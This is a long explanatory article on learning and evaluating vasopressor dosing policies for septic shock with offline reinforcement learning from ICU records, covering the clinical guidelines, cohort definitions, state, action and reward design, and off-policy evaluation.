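# Learning and evaluating vasopressor dosing policies for sepsis from intensive-care records

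## Septic shock, vasopressors and the decision to be learned

Vasopressors are drugs that narrow blood vessels and so raise blood pressure. Clinicians in intensive care units give them to patients in septic shock, a severe complication of infection, and adjust the dose many times over several days. Researchers have tried to improve on those adjustments with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which sequence of actions leads to the best long-run result. They use the records of past patients, which show how ill each patient was from hour to hour, what treatment the clinicians gave, and whether the patient lived.

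### The illness and the drugs

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as a disordered response to infection that damages the patient's organs badly enough to threaten life. The international treatment guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), put the yearly toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths.

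Clinicians grade the damage with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems (lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), for a total of 0 to 24. A rise of 2 or more in a patient with an infection marks sepsis, and more than 10% of such patients die in hospital. The circulation points depend partly on treatment, which matters for any program that learns from the score. In the update by Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, a patient on a low dose of norepinephrine, up to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min), has 2 circulation points. Adding vasopressin raises this to 3, even if nothing else has changed.

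In septic shock, blood vessels widen and respond poorly to the body's signals, blood pressure falls, and tissues run short of oxygen. A patient meets the working definition if, after receiving enough fluid, they still need a vasopressor to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above and their blood lactate, a rough sign of oxygen shortage in the tissues, is above 2 mmol/L. More than 40% of patients who meet both conditions die in hospital.

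Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure over one heartbeat. The usual estimate is the lower blood-pressure reading plus a third of the gap between the lower and upper readings, so a patient at 90/45 has an estimated MAP of 60. The brain and kidneys can keep their blood flow steady across a range of pressures. Prescott and colleagues explain that below a MAP of roughly 60, blood flow to the organs falls as pressure falls.

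Norepinephrine is the usual first drug. According to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a 2026 review, it acts mainly on alpha-1 receptors in the vessel walls, tightening both arteries and veins, and the tighter veins push pooled blood back towards the heart. Clinicians dose it by body weight and can turn it up or down within minutes. Vasopressin, a hormone, acts on different receptors, which gives clinicians another way to tighten the vessels when norepinephrine is losing its effect. *Hemodynamic effects of adjunct arginine vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock*, a 2025 registry study, reports that the previous edition of the guidelines advised a fixed rate of up to 0.03 units a minute, regardless of the patient's weight. Clinicians therefore have to decide how much norepinephrine to give, while for vasopressin they mostly decide whether and when to give it. To compare patients on different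 mixtures of these drugs, researchers convert each mixture to a norepinephrine equivalent, the dose of norepinephrine alone that would count as the same amount of support.

Too little support leaves organs short of blood. The 2026 commentary *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* reports that the odds of kidney injury, heart-muscle injury and death in hospital rise with the time a patient spends below the target pressure. It also cautions that an adequate MAP does not guarantee adequate blood flow in the tissues. Too much support can also do harm. According to *Five things the intensivist cannot forget in the management of septic shock* (2026), norepinephrine and other catecholamines can set off fast heart rhythms, increase the heart's need for oxygen, cut blood flow to the limbs and gut, and disturb the immune response.

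### The decision at the bedside

For example, a 68-year-old woman with pneumonia who weighs 70 kg might have received 2.1 litres of fluid (30 mL/kg) and be on norepinephrine at 0.20 µg/kg/min. Her MAP is 57 and her lactate is 4. Her clinician can give more fluid, raise the norepinephrine, add vasopressin, or combine these, and will have to decide again in an hour or two using new measurements.

More fluid helps only if it makes her heart pump more blood. Only about half of patients respond this way, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review. In the others the excess builds up, and fluid overload is associated with longer ventilation, worsening kidney injury and higher mortality. More norepinephrine will probably raise her blood pressure, but it also exposes her to more of a drug that can injure her. Vasopressin may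 let the clinician keep the norepinephrine dose lower, though it may also reduce blood flow to the fingers and toes.

When she improves, the clinician has to decide how fast to wean her off the drugs and which to reduce first. In the 65 trial of 2020, summarised by the trial-appraisal site Critical Care Reviews, British researchers randomised 2,600 patients aged 65 or over to a MAP target of 60–65 or to usual care. While on vasopressors, the usual-care patients had a median MAP of 72.6, well above the 65 that guidelines then advised. One explanation is that clinicians turn the infusion up when pressure drops below target but may leave it alone when pressure drifts above. Patients with the lower target received a median total of 17.7 mg of norepinephrine equivalent, against 26.4 mg under usual care. At 90 days, 41.0% of the lower-target patients had died, against 43.8% of the usual-care patients,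 a difference that chance could explain.

### What the 2026 guidelines settle

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's panel grades each recommendation as strong, meaning it applies to nearly all patients, or conditional, meaning it may depend on the patient's circumstances. The panel separately rates the certainty of the evidence. It gives the following advice on the choices facing the woman with pneumonia.

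| Decision | 2026 advice | Strength; certainty of evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid or vasopressor first | Fluid, then a vasopressor if pressure stays low | Conditional; very low | When shock is unstable enough to start both at once |
| More fluid after the first 30 mL/kg | Either a liberal or a restrictive approach | Conditional; low | The choice between them |
| MAP target | 65 mm Hg at first | Strong; moderate | The dose that will hold it |
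| MAP target from age 65 | 60–65 mm Hg at first | Conditional; low | When to depart from it |
| First drug | Norepinephrine, ahead of vasopressin | Conditional; low | Exceptions for particular patients |
| Second drug | Vasopressin, if norepinephrine doses are climbing | Conditional; moderate | The norepinephrine dose at which to add it |
| Third drug | Epinephrine, if MAP is still inadequate | Conditional; very low | When to add it |

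The advice on blood pressure has the strongest evidence. In one trial, a target of 80–85 mm Hg did not lower mortality compared with 65–70 mm Hg, and it caused more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. For patients aged 65 and over, the panel's pooled analysis found about 11% fewer deaths, in relative terms, with lower targets. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, the official list of recommendations, has no entry on how fast to reduce vasopressors or in what order.

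The panel suggests adding vasopressin as a second drug when norepinephrine is "escalating" but names no threshold. Panel members who use vasopressin reported starting it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min, with an interquartile range of 0.2 to 0.5. One intensive care unit, described in *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility*, adds it once norepinephrine passes 0.1 µg/kg/min and blood pressure is still inadequate. Clinicians also differ in their reasons for adding a second drug. In a European survey cited in *Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)*, a 2025 trial protocol, some physicians based the decision on a maximum dose of the first drug, and others wanted to limit its side effects at any dose.

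Prescott and colleagues compare their own practice with an observational study in which a reinforcement learning model suggested starting vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, whereas the clinicians in the records had started it at 0.37. They do not base the guidelines' recommendation on these figures, and they call for further research into the norepinephrine dose and the stage of shock at which to add a second drug. For the woman with pneumonia, who is still hypotensive at 0.20, the guidelines give a general direction but no specific norepinephrine dose at which to add one.

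### The same decision in mathematical form

Reinforcement learning requires framing the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. Here, the model divides the patient's stay into four-hour steps.

At each step t, the patient is in a state, s_t, which includes what is known about her, such as age, MAP, lactate, SOFA score, fluid so far and current doses. The clinician takes an action, a_t, such as raising norepinephrine to 0.30 or adding vasopressin. The patient then moves to a new state, and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ from state s after action a. The Markov assumption is that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. If a nurse notices mottled skin and nobody charts it, the state omits that sign, even if it influenced the clinician's decision.

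A reward, r_t, scores the result of each step. A simple scheme gives 1 if the patient survives and 0 if she dies, with nothing in between. Researchers can also reward earlier signs of progress, such as a falling SOFA score, but since that score counts vasopressors as organ failure, such a reward partly penalises the treatment itself. The return, G, adds up the rewards over the whole stay:

G = Σ γ^t r_t

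Here Σ means "sum over all steps", and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If the patient goes home after 18 steps, or three days, the reward arrives at t = 17. Her survival is worth 0.84 with γ = 0.99, but only 0.17 with γ = 0.9. A low discount factor therefore favours a lower chance of quick recovery over a higher chance of slow recovery, a preference few clinicians would choose deliberately.

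A policy, π, is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the average return that patients in that state would obtain if clinicians followed the policy from then on. With the 1-or-0 reward and no discounting (γ = 1), the value is the probability of survival. The aim is to find the policy with the highest value.

To choose between treatments, the program needs a value for each action as well. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the clinician takes action a in state s and makes the best available choice at every later step. The Bellman equation ties each such value to the values one step later:

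Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The value Q of an action in a given state is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action a′, averaged over the possible next states s′ according to their probabilities. The "max" term selects the best next action. A program can start with arbitrary values for Q, apply the equation repeatedly, and stop when the values settle. The best policy then takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

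As an example with invented numbers, suppose that in four hours the woman with pneumonia will be either stable, with a value of 0.8, or worse, with a value of 0.4, and that there is no reward in the meantime. If raising norepinephrine alone gives her a 60% chance of being stable, then Q = 0.99 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4), or about 0.63. If adding vasopressin gives her a 70% chance, its Q is about 0.67 and the program recommends vasopressin. But if the true chance with vasopressin is 60%, the two options tie, and at 50% the recommendation is wrong. The right choice therefore depends on the transition probabilities, which nobody knows.

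### Learning from records alone

Standard reinforcement learning finds such probabilities, or the Q values directly, by trial and error. A program learning a board game can lose a million times without harming anyone, but using the same method in septic shock would mean giving patients doses without any reason to think them good, to see what happened. A simulator that behaved like real patients would avoid this, but Singer and colleagues judged that neither animal models nor computer simulations can properly reproduce the diversity of sepsis.

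In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from stored records alone and never tries an action on a patient. The behaviour policy is the probability that the clinicians in those records chose each treatment in each state. Off-policy evaluation is the attempt to estimate, from the same kind of records, how patients would have fared under a different policy.

The effect of a treatment is hard to estimate from patient records because clinicians' reasons for giving it also affect the outcome, a problem statisticians call confounding by indication. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) discusses a study by Sacha and colleagues of 1,409 patients from two large American databases. Compared with patients who started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 9 µg a minute, those who started at 28 had nearly twice the odds of death, and those who started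 at 72 had nearly four times the odds. Rimawi interprets this mainly as a sign of how sick the late starters already were. Once the investigators adjusted for severity, the number of hours between the onset of shock and the first vasopressin made no significant difference. A program trained on such records could still learn from the association with norepinephrine dose that starting vasopressin early saves lives.

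Researchers disagree about how much such learning can achieve. Some think that policies learned from the records can improve on clinicians' current dosing, and they cite the lower mortality they estimate for those policies. Critics reply that these estimated gains are not evidence of benefit to any patient. Others would keep the algorithm but give it a smaller role than choosing the dose. Researchers also disagree about whether records can be used to infer how a patient would have responded to another treatment, whether the differences between clinicians' practices are close enough to an experiment, and whether anyone can judge a policy before using it. Another dispute is how far the randomised trials of fluids and vasopressors support the learned policies' recommendations.

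## How intensive-care records become states, actions and outcomes

Intensive-care staff keep charts to look after patients, so researchers who want a program to learn from those charts must first decide which patients had sepsis, when it began, how to fill gaps in the measurements, how finely to divide the doses and what to score as success. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset and found that the measured performance of learning algorithms can change significantly with how researchers set up the decision problem.

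### The databases

Most studies use de-identified American records. MIMIC-III covers 61,532 intensive-care admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston teaching hospital, from 2001 to 2012. MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital and covers more than 60,000 patients from 2008 to 2019. The eICU database pools records from many hospitals that share a remote-monitoring system. A much larger collection from that system, the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), holds over 3.3 million admissions to 459 units.

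*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used MIMIC-III to build the AI Clinician, the best-known system in the field, and tested it on eRI. The two sources differ greatly in quality. MIMIC-III patients had an average of 31 vasopressor entries a day. In eRI, so many hospitals had fewer than six a day that the team dropped 331 of the 459 units. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, adds that eRI contained over 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine and that many hospitals had not recorded infusion pump rates.

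When chart entries are sparse, researchers have to guess how long an infusion ran. *DRIFT* (2026), a forecasting study, assumed that an infusion charted in eICU continued for 120 minutes. If a nurse charts a drip at 10:00 and next at 14:00, the resulting data show no drug from 12:00 to 14:00, although the drip may have kept running.

### Which patients had sepsis, and from when

The charts do not date the infection or the rise in SOFA score that Sepsis-3 requires, so researchers infer the infection from how clinicians responded to it. Komorowski and colleagues looked for patients who had received antibiotics and had blood or another fluid sampled for culture. The sample had to follow the antibiotic within 24 hours, or the antibiotic had to follow the sample within 72 hours. They dated sepsis to the earlier of the two events. They also assumed that every patient had a SOFA score of zero before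 falling ill, so long-standing kidney failure could count as new damage.

Other studies use different rules to identify sepsis. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) requires antibiotics and cultures within 24 hours of each other. *MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) accepts either antibiotics or a positive culture, and dates sepsis to when the SOFA score has risen by 2. Suppose clinicians take blood from the woman with pneumonia at 08:00 and start antibiotics at 10:00, and her SOFA score rises by 2 at 14:00. Her sepsis begins at 08:00 under the AI Clinician's rule and at 14:00 under the *MIMIC-Sepsis* rule. The AI Clinician's data run from 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after, so the six-hour difference changes which part of her illness enters the data. Inconsistent onset rules also make studies hard to compare, so *Subtle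 Variation in Sepsis-III Definitions Influences Predictive Performance of Machine Learning*, from the British research group DataSig, examines how such variations affect three predictive models.

All these teams exclude children, and most exclude patients with no record of whether they survived. Komorowski and colleagues also removed patients whose clinicians had withdrawn treatment. When doctors judge care futile, they stop the vasopressors and the patient dies, and a program should not learn from these decisions as if they were attempts at a cure. The team inferred withdrawal when patients had received vasopressors, were off them when the data window closed, and died within 24 hours. This rule would also remove a patient who died after her clinicians weaned her too early, although a dosing program should learn from that mistake.

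Some studies set a minimum length of stay. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) dropped stays under 24 hours and patients with more than 60% of their data missing. *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (2026) kept only patients who had received a vasopressor and had at least 24 hours of data. Both 24-hour minimums exclude patients who die on the first day, when dosing decisions are most urgent. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) required a discharge summary for every patient and kept stays of between 12 hours and 21 days.

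The smallest cohort in the table below is from Jeter and colleagues, critics of the AI Clinician, who included only patients given both fluids and vasopressors. This excludes patients whom clinicians treated without vasopressors. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues object that whether to start a drug at all is among the hardest decisions in medicine.

| Study | Database | Main restriction beyond sepsis | Size |
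|---|---|---|---|
| Jeter and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Received both fluids and vasopressors | 5,366 |
| Xu and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | At least 24 hours; limited missing data | 7,501 |
| *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* | MIMIC-IV | Received vasopressors; at least 24 hours of data | 10,826 |
| Komorowski and colleagues | MIMIC-III | No withdrawal of treatment; fluids recorded | 17,083 |
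| Tan and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | Discharge summary; last unit stay of the admission | 25,370 |
| Huang and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | No very early deaths; plausible fluid records | 35,239 |

A larger cohort does not always have more data on vasopressor use. In Huang and colleagues' cohort, 16.9% of patients received vasopressors, or about 5,950 people. The AI Clinician's MIMIC-III cohort was half the size, but 35.3% of its patients received them, or 6,023 people. Most patients in either dataset are much less ill than the woman with pneumonia. Only 12.4% of the larger cohort met the study's definition of septic shock.

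### States

Each window of a patient's stay, usually four hours long, becomes one state. Tan and colleagues describe a typical set of 48 variables: 24 laboratory values, 11 vital signs and related measures, 8 items on background and severity (such as age, weight and SOFA score), ventilation and inspired oxygen, two measures of fluid output, and the time since sepsis began. When a window contains several readings, researchers average some variables, such as heart rate, and add up others, such as urine output. A four-hour average can hide a short collapse in blood pressure. Timestamps can also mislead. Laboratory results carry the time of the blood draw, so the AI Clinician's states included some results that doctors did not yet have.

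Researchers usually fill a missing value by carrying the last one forward. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) does this without stating a time limit, and uses the median if a patient has no earlier value. Huang and colleagues limit how long each variable's value can be carried forward, with longer limits for stable variables such as weight. To fill the remaining gaps, they interpolate linearly for variables with under 5% missing and use values from similar patients for those with more. They discard variables with over 80% missing.

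Linear interpolation is a problem when learning a dosing policy because it fills gaps using future measurements. If lactate is 4 at 08:00 and 2 at 16:00, interpolation gives 3 at noon, but the 16:00 result would not be available for another four hours. *DRIFT* used only earlier values from the same stay, and filled gaps at the start with the median of the training data. It also recorded which values were measured and how old each one was.

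Those markers matter because missing values are themselves informative. Clinicians order a lactate test when they are worried, so a missing result may mean that the patient looked well. Gao (2025) makes this point in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and warns that simple methods of filling gaps often introduce bias. Microsoft's *mimic sepsis*, a public rewrite of the AI Clinician's code for building the cohort, lists numerous bug fixes and drops the original method of filling gaps because it was not reproducible.

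After filling the gaps, a team can sort the states into groups or keep them as lists of numbers. Komorowski and colleagues sorted them into 750 groups with k-means clustering, which places group centres among the data points and assigns each patient-window to its nearest centre. They added two end states, for death and discharge. They could then estimate each transition probability by counting. If 100 patients in group 12 received a certain treatment and 30 of them were in group 40 four hours later, the estimate is 0.3.

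The number of groups is a compromise between separating patients who need different care and keeping enough examples in each group. With 25 possible treatments, 750 groups give 18,750 combinations of state and treatment. The 13,666 training patients had about 14 windows each, or roughly 197,000 in all, an average of 10 or 11 examples per combination. Common treatments have many more and rare ones have almost none, so the team excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

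Most teams now keep the list of numbers and train a neural network to estimate Q from it. The network can distinguish a MAP of 57 from one of 63, but where few patients have similar values, its estimates are extrapolations from other patients. Some teams first compress the patient's history with another network. Whatever the format, the choice of variables limits the state. Tan and colleagues' 48 variables don't include the current vasopressor dose, so only indirect signs such as the SOFA score distinguish a patient with a MAP of 65 on a trace of norepinephrine from one who needs a very high dose for the same MAP. *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* adds the previous dose to the state at each step.

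### Actions

An infusion appears in MIMIC-IV as a row with a drug, a rate, a start and an end. For *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), researchers collected such rows for norepinephrine, epinephrine, phenylephrine, dopamine and vasopressin, and left out one-off injections. To turn a mixture into one number, *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* gives this formula for the norepinephrine equivalent:

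NE-Eq = norepinephrine + epinephrine + phenylephrine/10 + dopamine/100 + vasopressin × 2.5/60

The first four rates are in µg/kg/min. Dividing by 60 converts the vasopressin rate from units an hour to units a minute. The common fixed rate of 0.03 units a minute is 1.8 units an hour, which counts as 0.075 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. A patient on norepinephrine at 0.20 µg/kg/min plus vasopressin at this rate therefore has the same recorded dose as a patient on norepinephrine alone at 0.275 µg/kg/min. A program that learns from the total can recommend more support but not a specific drug.

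Researchers similarly weight each type of fluid by how much it expands the blood volume, using factors from 0.25 for dilute solutions to 8 for very concentrated ones.

The AI Clinician then places each four-hour window in a 5-by-5 grid, with five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. The lowest level of each is a zero dose, and the other four each hold a quarter of the non-zero doses in the data. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the same grid but with fixed boundaries that they consider clinically relevant.

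| Level | Vasopressor, AI Clinician (µg/kg/min) | Vasopressor, Sun and Tang (µg/kg/min) | Fluid, AI Clinician (mL per 4 h) | Fluid, Sun and Tang (mL per 4 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None | None |
| 1 | Up to 0.08 | Under 0.08 | 1–50 | Under 500 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.08–0.20 | 50–180 | 500–1,000 |
| 3 | 0.22–0.45 | 0.20–0.45 | 180–530 | 1,000–2,000 |
| 4 | Over 0.45 | 0.45 or more | Over 530 | 2,000 or more |

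The two grids have nearly the same boundaries for vasopressor levels but different ones for fluid levels. A 600 mL infusion is in the top level of one grid and the middle level of the other, so a finding that a policy favours high fluid levels means little without the boundaries.

Each level also groups doses that differ in clinically important ways. Doses of 0.5 and 1.5 µg/kg/min both fall in the top vasopressor level, so they count as the same action. Level 3 covers most of the range in which members of the guideline panel start vasopressin. Both teams record the highest dose in the window, so ten minutes at 0.30 µg/kg/min followed by hours at 0.10 counts the same as four hours at 0.30. Huang and colleagues use the total dose over the window, which distinguishes those two cases but not a brief high dose from a long low one with the same total. The AI Clinician converts a recommended level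 back into a dose by taking the median of the doses in that level.

### Absolute, continuous and directional doses

With a dose grid, the program chooses an absolute dose, whereas clinicians usually raise, hold or lower the current one. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared these ways of expressing a dose in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, using patient records from eICU and MIMIC-IV. All the patients were in a first episode of septic shock and already on norepinephrine, so the comparison doesn't show when to start it.

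At each step, most of their programs decided whether to give vasopressin and chose a norepinephrine dose of up to 0.5 µg/kg/min. The continuous version could choose any dose in that range, while the block version chose from 3, 5 or 10 equal bins. The stepwise version changed the current dose in steps of 0.05 µg/kg/min, by at most 0.1 or 0.2 at a time, and could not jump from a very low dose to a very high one. Of two further programs, one decided only whether to give vasopressin, and the other chose only the norepinephrine dose, from 10 bins, using a network with a memory of earlier steps.

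The first of two tests used a reward of +10 for survival and −10 for death, with a small penalty for drug use. The second used a more detailed reward from OVISS, a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin. It estimated each policy's return by weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled the policy's. The clinicians' average return in this test was 112 points.

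| How the program expresses the dose | Share of steps with vasopressin, first test | Estimated gain over clinicians in points, second test (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin on or off only | 79.8% | 5.5 (2.0 to 9.1) |
| Continuous norepinephrine | 77.8% | 6.8 (−0.8 to 14.2) |
| 3 bins | 76.8% | 9.0 (2.6 to 15.3) |
| 5 bins | 96.3% | 27.8 (19.8 to 35.8) |
| 10 bins | 92.3% | 29.5 (20.1 to 38.3) |
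| Steps, at most 0.1 | 12.4% | Not reported |
| Steps, at most 0.2 | 97.3% | Not reported |
| 10 bins with memory, norepinephrine only | — | 43.4 (33.6 to 54.1) |

Zou and colleagues describe a more than threefold improvement in expected reward, based on gains over clinicians of 29.5 points for 10 dose bins and 6.8 for continuous doses. The estimated returns differ much less, at about 142 and 119. Part of the gap may also come from the search method, since the continuous program chose the best of 50 randomly sampled doses at each step. In the first test, continuous doses and 10 bins performed almost equally well. The stepwise program with the larger limit did best in that test but is missing from the published results of the second, so it remains unclear whether directional dosing is better.

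The vasopressin column is harder to explain clinically. Clinicians gave this second drug in 38.8% of steps. The stepwise programs recommended it in 12% to 97% of steps, depending on the step limit and the strength of a penalty on unfamiliar actions. The patients and their outcomes were the same throughout, so these design choices alone caused the variation.

### Outcomes as rewards

The most common reward is based on survival and given at the end of the stay. Komorowski and colleagues give +100 for survival and −100 for death, Gao gives +1 and −1, and Sun and Tang give +100 and 0. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but penalizing death can. Because discounting shrinks later penalties, a policy scores higher if it postpones a death it cannot prevent, unless the reward for death is 0.

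Teams also disagree about when to measure survival. Komorowski and colleagues used survival at 90 days in MIMIC-III, arguing that longer-term survival is what matters to patients. In eRI they had to use death in hospital because the database has no later follow-up. Xu and colleagues prefer survival to discharge from intensive care. They argue that a death 60 days after the patient has left cannot be attributed to a dosing program. In the cohort of Huang and colleagues, 14.5% of patients died in hospital and 25.1% had died by 90 days, so a reward based on hospital survival would count roughly two in five of the patients who died within 90 days as successes.

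A single number at the end is also a weak signal. It has to be shared among up to 18 decisions, and a robust patient may survive poor dosing while a very sick one dies despite good care. Many researchers therefore add rewards along the way. Tan and colleagues set out a widely used one based on SOFA and lactate:

r_t = c₀ tanh(number of failing organ systems) + c₁ (SOFA_t+1 − SOFA_t) + c₂ tanh(lactate_t+1 − lactate_t)

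A survival reward is added at the last step. The coefficients c₀, c₁ and c₂ are fixed so that organ failure and rising values lower the reward, and the function tanh flattens large numbers towards 1. For one, two and three failing organ systems, tanh gives 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995, so the first term is nearly the same for two failing systems as for three.

The OVISS reward, as Zou and colleagues describe it, gives 1 point for every step the patient is alive and subtracts 20 if the patient dies in hospital. It adds 1 point if lactate falls within six hours, 1 if a low MAP reaches 65 within four hours, 3 if the SOFA score falls within six hours, and 1 if the norepinephrine dose falls within four hours. The point for each step alive rewards long stays. Without the bonuses, a patient who dies after 60 steps scores 60 − 20 = 40, and one who recovers and leaves after 30 steps scores 30. With the discount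 factor of 0.95 that Zou and colleagues used in training, the scores are about 18.1 and 15.7. The bonuses may outweigh this effect in practice, but a higher return under this reward does not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

Blood pressure is the most tempting intermediate reward because staff measure it constantly and vasopressors change it within minutes. Xu and colleagues warn against a rule that gives a point whenever mean arterial pressure (MAP) is between 70 and 80 mmHg, because the program can collect points by giving more drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule applies at each of 18 steps and survival adds 10 points. A high-dose policy keeps MAP in range for 17 steps and 70% of its patients survive, for an average of 17 + 7 = 24. A gentler policy keeps MAP in range for 10 steps and 80% survive, for an average of 10 + 8 = 18. A program maximizing total reward would choose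 the high-dose policy, even though more patients die under it. Komorowski and colleagues give this kind of risk as a reason for rewarding survival alone, and cite trials in which treatments that improved short-term measurements failed to improve survival or reduced it.

### Rewards from potential functions and discharge summaries

Xu and colleagues' own method, medR, rewards improvement in a patient's condition and charges for treatment. A potential function, Φ, gives each state a health score, and the reward is the change in that score minus a cost:

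r_t = γΦ(s_t+1, t+1) − Φ(s_t, t) − λC(a_t)

C(a_t) is the treatment penalty, which is larger for larger doses, and λ sets its weight. The health score rates several measurements by how close each is to a healthy value and adds up the ratings. It gives less weight to old readings and shrinks as the stay goes on. In the sum of discounted rewards, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving γ^T Φ_T − Φ_0 minus the treatment penalties, where T is the number of steps. Keeping a patient in the same acceptable state for ten more steps therefore adds no reward, whereas the MAP rule would add ten points.

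Xu and colleagues use a large language model to select the measurements, with clinicians checking the selection, and to write many candidate reward functions as computer code. They then rank the candidates by how well their totals correlate with survival and stable SOFA scores, with fresh data, and with improvement at low doses. The reward has no term for death. Deaths influence it indirectly, because the team uses survival in the ranking and gives the model each measurement's correlation with mortality before the selection. An older theorem guarantees that adding a change in potential to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Xu and colleagues use the change in potential as the whole reward, so the theorem does not guarantee that their best policy is also best for survival.

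For sepsis, the estimated return was −54.5 for the clinicians and −12.4 for medR, an improvement of 77%. A conventional reward based only on SOFA reached −13.1, an improvement of 76%, and its confidence interval overlaps with medR's. A policy trained on survival alone scored much lower, at −45.3. But every policy was scored with another reward function written by a language model, so survival under that policy remains unknown despite its low score.

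Tan and colleagues took their reward from what doctors wrote. A language model read each discharge summary and scored the patient's course from 1, for death after a rapid and possibly preventable decline, to 5, for survival with a good recovery. On 150 summaries its agreement with three clinicians was nearly as high as theirs with each other (0.910 against 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A neural network then learned a reward for each step such that, for any two patients, the one with the better summary would tend to have the higher total:

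P(patient i did better than patient j) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

R_i is the sum of patient i's step rewards. Pairs get more weight when their scores are far apart and when the summaries discuss sepsis treatment in detail. This lets the reward distinguish a survivor who goes home well from one with lasting organ damage, which a reward based only on survival cannot do.

The team judged the resulting policy by comparing patients' outcomes with how far clinicians had departed from it. After adjustment for severity at the start, each standard deviation of departure was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of death in hospital, much the same as for policies trained on mortality. It was also associated with 0.84 fewer days alive without organ support in the first week, a stronger association than for policies trained on the other rewards. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404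 patients from Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues present these results as associations, and the results should be read cautiously because departures from the policy, which favours light treatment, are largest for patients on high doses. Many of those patients deteriorated after the starting measurements used in the adjustment.

### One patient, from chart rows to a record

Invented chart entries for the woman with pneumonia illustrate the whole process. Sun and Tang pair the state from one window with the treatment in the next, so her state comes from 08:00 to 12:00 and the action from 12:00 to 16:00. Other papers, such as *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026), take both from the same window.

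| Time | Chart row | Processing |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | Lactate 4.0 mmol/L | Carry forward, as there is no newer result by 12:00 |
| 08:15, 09:40, 11:30 | MAP 55, 58, 58 | Average: 57 |
| 08:00–12:00 | Urine 25, 30, 20, 25 mL | Sum: 100 mL |
| 08:00–13:00 | Norepinephrine 0.20 µg/kg/min | Current dose in the state: 0.20 |
| 12:15–13:15 | Standard salt solution, 600 mL | Count at full volume |
| 12:30 | Phenylephrine, single injection | Discard |
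| 13:00–16:00 | Norepinephrine 0.26 µg/kg/min | Add to vasopressin |
| 14:00–16:00 | Vasopressin 1.8 units/h | Convert: 0.075 µg/kg/min |
| 12:45, 14:10, 15:40 | MAP 61, 67, 70 | Average for the next state: 66 |
| 15:00 | Lactate 3.1 mmol/L | Use in the next state |

Her highest combined dose is 0.26 + 0.075 = 0.335 µg/kg/min, which is vasopressor level 3 in Sun and Tang's grid, and her 600 mL of fluid is fluid level 2. Her clinician raised norepinephrine and added a second drug, but keeping her on norepinephrine alone at 0.20 would also have been level 3. In the AI Clinician's grid, the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is 0.22, so the same decision moves her from level 2 to level 3.

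The reward depends on the scheme. Her SOFA score stays at 9. For the potential function, her health score rises from an assumed 0.40 to 0.55, and the drug penalty is 0.05.

| Reward | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival at the end | Stay not over | 0 |
| OVISS | 1 (alive) + 1 (lactate fell) + 1 (MAP reached 65) | 3 |
| MAP between 70 and 80 | Average is 66 | 0 |
| Potential function | 0.99 × 0.55 − 0.40 − 0.05 | 0.09 |

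With the survival reward and only five of the state variables, the finished record is:

- **State:** MAP 57, lactate 4.0, urine 100 mL, vasopressor dose 0.20, SOFA 9
- **Action:** fluid level 2, vasopressor level 3
- **Reward:** 0
- **Next state:** MAP 66, lactate 3.1, urine 160 mL, vasopressor dose 0.335, SOFA 9

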